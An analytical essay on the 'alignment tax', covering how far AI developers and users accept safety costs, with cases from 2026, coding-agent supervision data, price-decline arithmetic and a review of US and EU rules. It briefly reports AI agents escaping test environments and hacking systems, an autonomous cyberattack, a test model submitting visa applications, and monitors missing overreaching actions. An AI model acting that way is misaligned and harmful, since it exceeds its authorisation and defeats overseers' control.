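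More delay may follow. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but it has not published by how much. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The proposal is based on the "safety case" used in other dangerous industries, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. If aircraft software is any guide, producing that evidence could become one of the larger costs.

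No law forced OpenAI to make these pauses, but it did not choose them as freely as Google chose bounds checks. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's president was due at the White House the day after the company announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Accepting a delay may have helped it avoid stricter rules or a worse incident. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI valued the combination of safety, goodwill and political peace more than the lost time, but not how much each contributed to the decision.

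Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about the August decision that AI companies needed common safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI did act alone in a competitive market, but its pauses lasted days or weeks and it kept its customer products running, so we don't yet know whether it would accept a much longer delay.

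### Promises that companies weakened or did not keep

In February 2026, six months before OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. It replaced the promise with a weaker commitment to consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the change in a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic unsafe.

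Anthropic dropped its old promise without having announced any training pause under it, so the change is evidence about the penalty the company expected, not one it was already bearing. The change fits the models' prediction that developers will accept larger penalties when their rivals face the same rule or are too far behind to benefit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for the industry to slow down, and Altman has supported the idea. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, so an agreement between rivals could also bring legal costs.

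OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it added a section to its Preparedness Framework about rivals that release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. AINews quotes OpenAI as writing that in this case "we may adjust our requirements." The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It did not use this clause to avoid the pauses of 2026. It is now rewriting the whole framework, which could make the rules stricter or looser.

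In July 2023, OpenAI also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team, which OpenAI dissolved less than a year later. Leike resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and several people familiar with its work told Fortune that the team never received the promised amount.

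OpenAI's four-year pledge runs until July 2027, and other teams at the company also work on safety, so outsiders cannot prove that OpenAI broke it. The pledge covered 20% of the company's 2023 computing power, which would be only 2% of the total if that power grew tenfold. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, but it did not repeat the 20% figure.

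Time for safety testing seems to have shrunk as well. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after testing and adjusting it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months were getting only days with newer models. Competition had grown much stronger by then, which could explain the change, but so could automated tests that made the work faster. OpenAI wrote that month that it was building more of these tests to keep up with frequent updates. If they are as thorough as human testing, OpenAI shortened the delay without giving up safety. However, a few days leave little time to discover a problem that no test was designed to find.

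### DALL·E 2 and its less restricted rivals

Leike's main example of customers turning away from a safer product is DALL·E 2. OpenAI launched it in April 2022 with restrictions that he counts as a performance tax. Two competing image generators, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them.

Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. Anyone could download and modify Stable Diffusion for free, while DALL·E 2 ran only on OpenAI's computers and charged users after a small free allowance. Midjourney's pictures had a distinctive style that many people liked. OpenAI also kept a waiting list until September 2022, by which time both rivals were open to the public.

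The waiting list for DALL·E 2 makes the example especially hard to interpret. OpenAI used the list partly to learn about misuse before admitting more people, so safety measures may have lost OpenAI customers by delaying access as well as by blocking requests. But a free program that people could run at home would probably have spread faster than DALL·E 2 even if both had the same restrictions. The episode is consistent with Leike's fear that a modest performance tax can drive customers away, but it doesn't show how many left for that reason.

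### How users supervise coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands to complete a programming task, provide better evidence about customers. Many of them ask for permission before taking an action that could do damage. Reading these requests takes time, so whether users keep reading them or turn them off shows whether they accept slower work in exchange for oversight.

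Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, that new users of its agent, Claude Code, let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The following month, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw.

At that rate, a user reads about 14 requests for each one they refuse. If each request takes ten seconds to read, that is nearly two and a half minutes per refusal. The time is well spent if the refused command would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have put a file in the wrong folder. Most users have seen far more mistakes like the misplaced file, which may be why many stop checking.

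Experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This may be better supervision, since people who approve nearly everything are probably not reading carefully. But if a single command does the harm, the user may interrupt too late.

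The figures do not prove that experience changes people's behaviour. Users who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen on the product, and may have trusted it more from the start. Some also run the agent on an isolated machine where a mistake would do little damage, so turning off the requests gives up very little safety. The data comes from a single company's product, and users of other agents may behave differently.

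Developers are now trying to provide the same protection with fewer interruptions, as Singapore's health service did with its virtual browser. Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. In March 2026 it introduced a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to run a similar tool, Auto-Review, which refers risky actions to the user for a decision.

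## Whether the record carries over to AI

AI developers made their largest known sacrifices for safety in the second half of 2026, so they have very little history of their own. Predicting what they will give up next means relying on older industries, economic reasoning or guesses about future research. The main forecasts disagree because they give different weight to customers, the kind of work, technical progress and the law.

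### Four forecasts

Jan Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for commercial models, but his argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* applies to companies in a highly competitive market where nobody enforces universal alignment standards. Even a developer without rivals would want a low tax, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers and every day of delay costs it sales.

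Leike offered the 10% as an illustration, not a measurement. It happens to match the threshold for memory protections in C++, but some governments and regulated companies buy sovereign clouds with list prices 10–30% above those of ordinary clouds, and they know what they get for the money. The forecast should hold best where customers cannot tell what they get for the tax, as is probably true of most chatbot users.

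Leike thinks a much larger penalty, 10-fold or even 100-fold, could be acceptable for AI that does alignment research. In his example, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of the research from 1% to only 11% of a new system's development cost, but a 100-fold penalty would make the research cost as much as developing the system. The 100-fold penalty would be affordable if the research started at 0.1% of the development cost, or if researchers had to do it only once. Leike also considers the second case, in which one discovery would solve alignment for every later system. The tax is then tolerable as long as people can raise enough money for the discovery.

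The 11% figure also assumes that the tax stays roughly constant across generations of AI. If it instead doubled the relative cost of the research with each generation, work that began at 1% of development cost would reach 32% after five generations. Delay matters even without customers, because if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike expects to be very hard to coordinate.

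Intelligence agencies' patience with old AI models fits this forecast, but an AI company's research team is less insulated than an intelligence agency. It shares computers with colleagues who are trying to build a better product than their rivals. Even if the company could bear a large performance penalty, the team may still lose the internal argument over resources, as Leike's former team at OpenAI sometimes did.

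Paul Christiano's second approach was to reduce the performance penalty for aligning AI, which would make willingness to accept it matter less. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses designing kinds of AI that are easier to align, and turning existing kinds into aligned ones without giving up much performance. He does not expect progress in AI to achieve these aims automatically. He distinguishes a system's competence from whether it is trying to do what people want. Competence may improve with time, but he thinks the problem of getting systems to try to do what people want will probably persist as they become more sophisticated.

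Some optimists go further and argue that safety work can be an "alignment windfall", which both helps align powerful AI and makes a company more money within a year or so. The usual example is training on human feedback, since most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to the unaligned model. Another is a research assistant that breaks a question into small steps, which makes its answers easier to check. Its users need to check those answers, so this also makes it a better product. Companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about, so on this view outsiders can make AI safer by finding more of them.

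Past cases, such as Anthropic's classifiers and verified encryption code, suggest that engineers can greatly reduce the performance penalty of a narrow protection. But people who argue for windfalls accept that other measures, such as stopping an AI system from seeking power or limiting how freely it explores while it learns, will probably reduce profits, so a company could adopt every windfall and still neglect those dangers.

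The remaining forecast is that rules binding every rival will determine how much developers sacrifice for safety. This follows from Leike's condition about enforced standards and fits Christiano's first approach, which, according to the EA Forum entry, includes coordination that would allow groups to pay the tax. In aviation, equal rules have kept software certification in place for decades, but Boeing still competed on pilot training, where the rules allowed it. The forecast therefore depends on whether governments regulate the parts of AI safety that require large sacrifices or only those that require small ones.

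### How AI differs from the older cases

Organizations that accepted a penalty and survived are probably overrepresented in the evidence. LOCK left detailed cost records because federal contract rules required them, but a start-up that sold a slower, safer product in 1988 and closed a year later would have left hardly any. The surviving cases therefore make accepting a penalty look safer than it was. Another bias works in the opposite direction, since nobody records the attacks that a protection prevented, so successful protections look less valuable than they were.

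Failures in the older cases, such as air crashes and the theft of Singapore's patient records, were often easy to see. AI incidents can happen inside a company's own systems, and outsiders may never hear of them. A State Department spokesman said that in October 2026 a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the incident prompted the first action by a new White House task force.

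The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Reporting should make companies more willing to accept performance penalties for control and security, because a company loses more from a failure that customers and officials find out about.

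The harms were also familiar. Engineers have long experience of crashes and leaks and can at least roughly estimate how often they happen, although Boeing still badly underestimated one such danger. Catastrophic risks from AI are much harder to study, because no AI system has caused the kind of catastrophe that worries safety researchers most. Nobody can therefore estimate from experience how much a safeguard reduces the risk. A cautious developer may accept a large performance penalty because the worst outcome is so bad, but an optimistic one can assume that the risk is close to zero, and there are no accident statistics to prove it wrong.

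In several of the older cases, technology changed slowly enough that a late product was still useful, like the old processor in the Perseverance rover. The VAX kernel is a better guide to AI, since newer machines overtook it before it could go on sale.

| How AI differs from many older cases | Likely effect on willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Only a few companies build the most capable models, so they can agree on standards more easily than thousands of software makers | raises it |
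| A catastrophe could harm the developers themselves | raises it, though race models suggest that competitors may still cut safety |
| Governments are paying close attention, so caution may earn goodwill | raises it |
| The first company to build a much more powerful system might gain a lasting advantage | lowers it |
| Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders | lowers it |
| Customers cannot easily tell whether a model is aligned | lowers it |
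| Rivals improve within months | lowers it |

Nobody can reliably add up these effects. But competition and customers' ignorance affect every release, while official attention depends partly on recent incidents and could fade. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came when that attention was unusually strong, so they may overstate what developers would accept in a quieter year.

### What a penalty costs in months

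Falling prices make it possible to express a performance tax as a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe work by the research group Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If safety makes a system k times as expensive to run, the number of months before the safe system costs what the unsafe one costs today is

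12 × ln k / ln 13

Doubling the cost is therefore equivalent to about 3.2 months of progress, a tenfold increase to about 10.8 months, and a 10% increase to two weeks.

A hospital might need a model good enough to summarize patient records and have no use for a more capable one. An ordinary model would cost it $10,000 a month, and a safer one would cost $20,000.

| Months from now | Ordinary model | Safer model | Extra cost |
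|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 3.2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 12 | $769 | $1,538 | $769 |

The tax stays at 100%, but it soon matters little to the hospital. After 3.2 months the safer model fits the hospital's original budget, and after a year the extra cost is less than a tenth of what it was at the start. Organizations with fixed needs can therefore accept a large percentage penalty if they can wait.

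A developer gets no such relief, because the same progress helps its rivals. If its model costs twice as much to run as a competitor's today and both get cheaper at the same rate, its model will still cost twice as much next year, and the developer will always be 3.2 months behind. Settling for today's level of ability would not help either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that free models that run on a home computer were a year or less behind the best ones, and concludes that a fixed level of ability would not give a company a lasting advantage.

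Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running the most advanced models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If a developer's bill triples, a 20% overhead on it also triples in dollars, even as the hospital's extra cost disappears.

A performance penalty on research can be worse than one on the finished product because the delay accumulates. A 20% overhead is likely to set a developer back by at most two months of progress a year. At that rate, the developer would be two months behind an otherwise identical rival after one year and four months behind after two.

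The conversion into months is only as accurate as the estimate of how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found that prices fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

| Increase in running cost | 75-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 4.7-fold a year | Zhu's 40% fall a year |
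|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 months | 0.4 months | 0.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 20% | 0.5 months | 0.9 months | 1.4 months | 4.3 months |
| Doubling | 1.9 months | 3.2 months | 5.4 months | 16 months |
| Tenfold | 6.4 months | 10.8 months | 18 months | 54 months |

Epoch AI's estimate follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's uses list prices per token (a short piece of text) across the whole range of models on sale, adjusted for their ability. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest suitable model will therefore do better than Zhu's figure suggests. Zhu also looked at the price of a completed task and found no clear fall, but that data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest, so it cannot test the 13-fold estimate. Zhu's main index did not fall between January and July 2026. The 3.2-month figure is therefore a reasonable guess for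 a flexible buyer with a simple task, but too optimistic for many others.

Readers of Roodman and Bye's post raised two more problems. One suggested that investors are covering AI companies' losses, which would mean that better technology explains only part of the fall in prices. Another pointed out that open-ended work also involves repeated attempts, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected the price of these to fall much more slowly.

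Human oversight becomes more expensive relative to computing as computing prices fall. Suppose a task uses $10 of computing and $10 of an employee's time to review the result. A year later, at Epoch's average rate, the computing costs 77 cents and the review still costs $10, so the review has gone from 100% of the computing cost to 1,300%. Companies will have a growing reason to replace human reviewers with AI monitors, which get cheaper as computing does. Anthropic's replacement of some permission requests with a classifier is an early example.

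### The rules in late 2026

A rule can remove the developer's disadvantage by applying to its rivals too, but only for the measures the rule requires. The American state laws mainly require documents, reports and audits. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) explains the Illinois audits.

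| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Costs it spreads across the companies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect on January 1, 2027 | publishing a safety framework, reporting critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | takes effect at the start of 2027 | an independent audit every year from 2028 |
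| White House accord | voluntary | a safety team, an outside auditor, internal standards, a board committee |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | none yet |

These duties should make failures more visible, and outsiders can check a company's conduct against the framework it publishes. But none of the American duties in the table sets a minimum amount of monitoring, requires a pause after an incident or forbids the release of a model that fails an alignment test, so a developer that takes these precautions still bears the cost alone.

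The penalties are small as well. New York's law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Even the smallest of these companies takes in more than that on an average day. If obeying the law meant delaying an important product by a week, a company that cared only about money might prefer the fine.

The White House accord addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. The task force did not discuss any new laws or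 rules at its first meeting in October.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

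Hiring an auditor is a very small burden compared with a 20% increase in computing or a month's delay to a new model. Each company sets its own standards, so it may be able to pass more easily by choosing an easy one. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor the same reason to please its client that Anderson saw in the laboratories that evaluate security products.

The accord does not bind every rival even in principle. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Meta's chief executive reportedly wrote the text. Companies that help write a rule can choose requirements they can easily meet, though they also know better than officials which controls are practical.

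An earlier federal measure concerns delay, which could be a larger penalty. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that a developer can give national security agencies access to its most capable hacking models before release. Developers need not take part, and the government cannot block a launch. A developer that waited an extra 30 days while its rival did not would lose as much ground, at Epoch's average rate, as it would from a 23% performance tax. The review need not add any delay if it takes place during the developer's own testing.

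European law is stronger on paper. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Three percent is about 11 days' revenue, enough to outweigh the savings from skipping many safeguards. Having a model kept off the European market could cost a company far more.

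But the EU has delayed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The delay applies to all companies, but it puts those that had already spent money on compliance at a disadvantage, because they now compete for up to two more years with companies that have not. Others may decide to wait until a deadline is certain before spending on compliance.

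The Commission's powers over general-purpose models may soon be tested. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law does not spread the burden of containing and monitoring models before release, the stage at which OpenAI accepted its 20% overhead and much of its delay.
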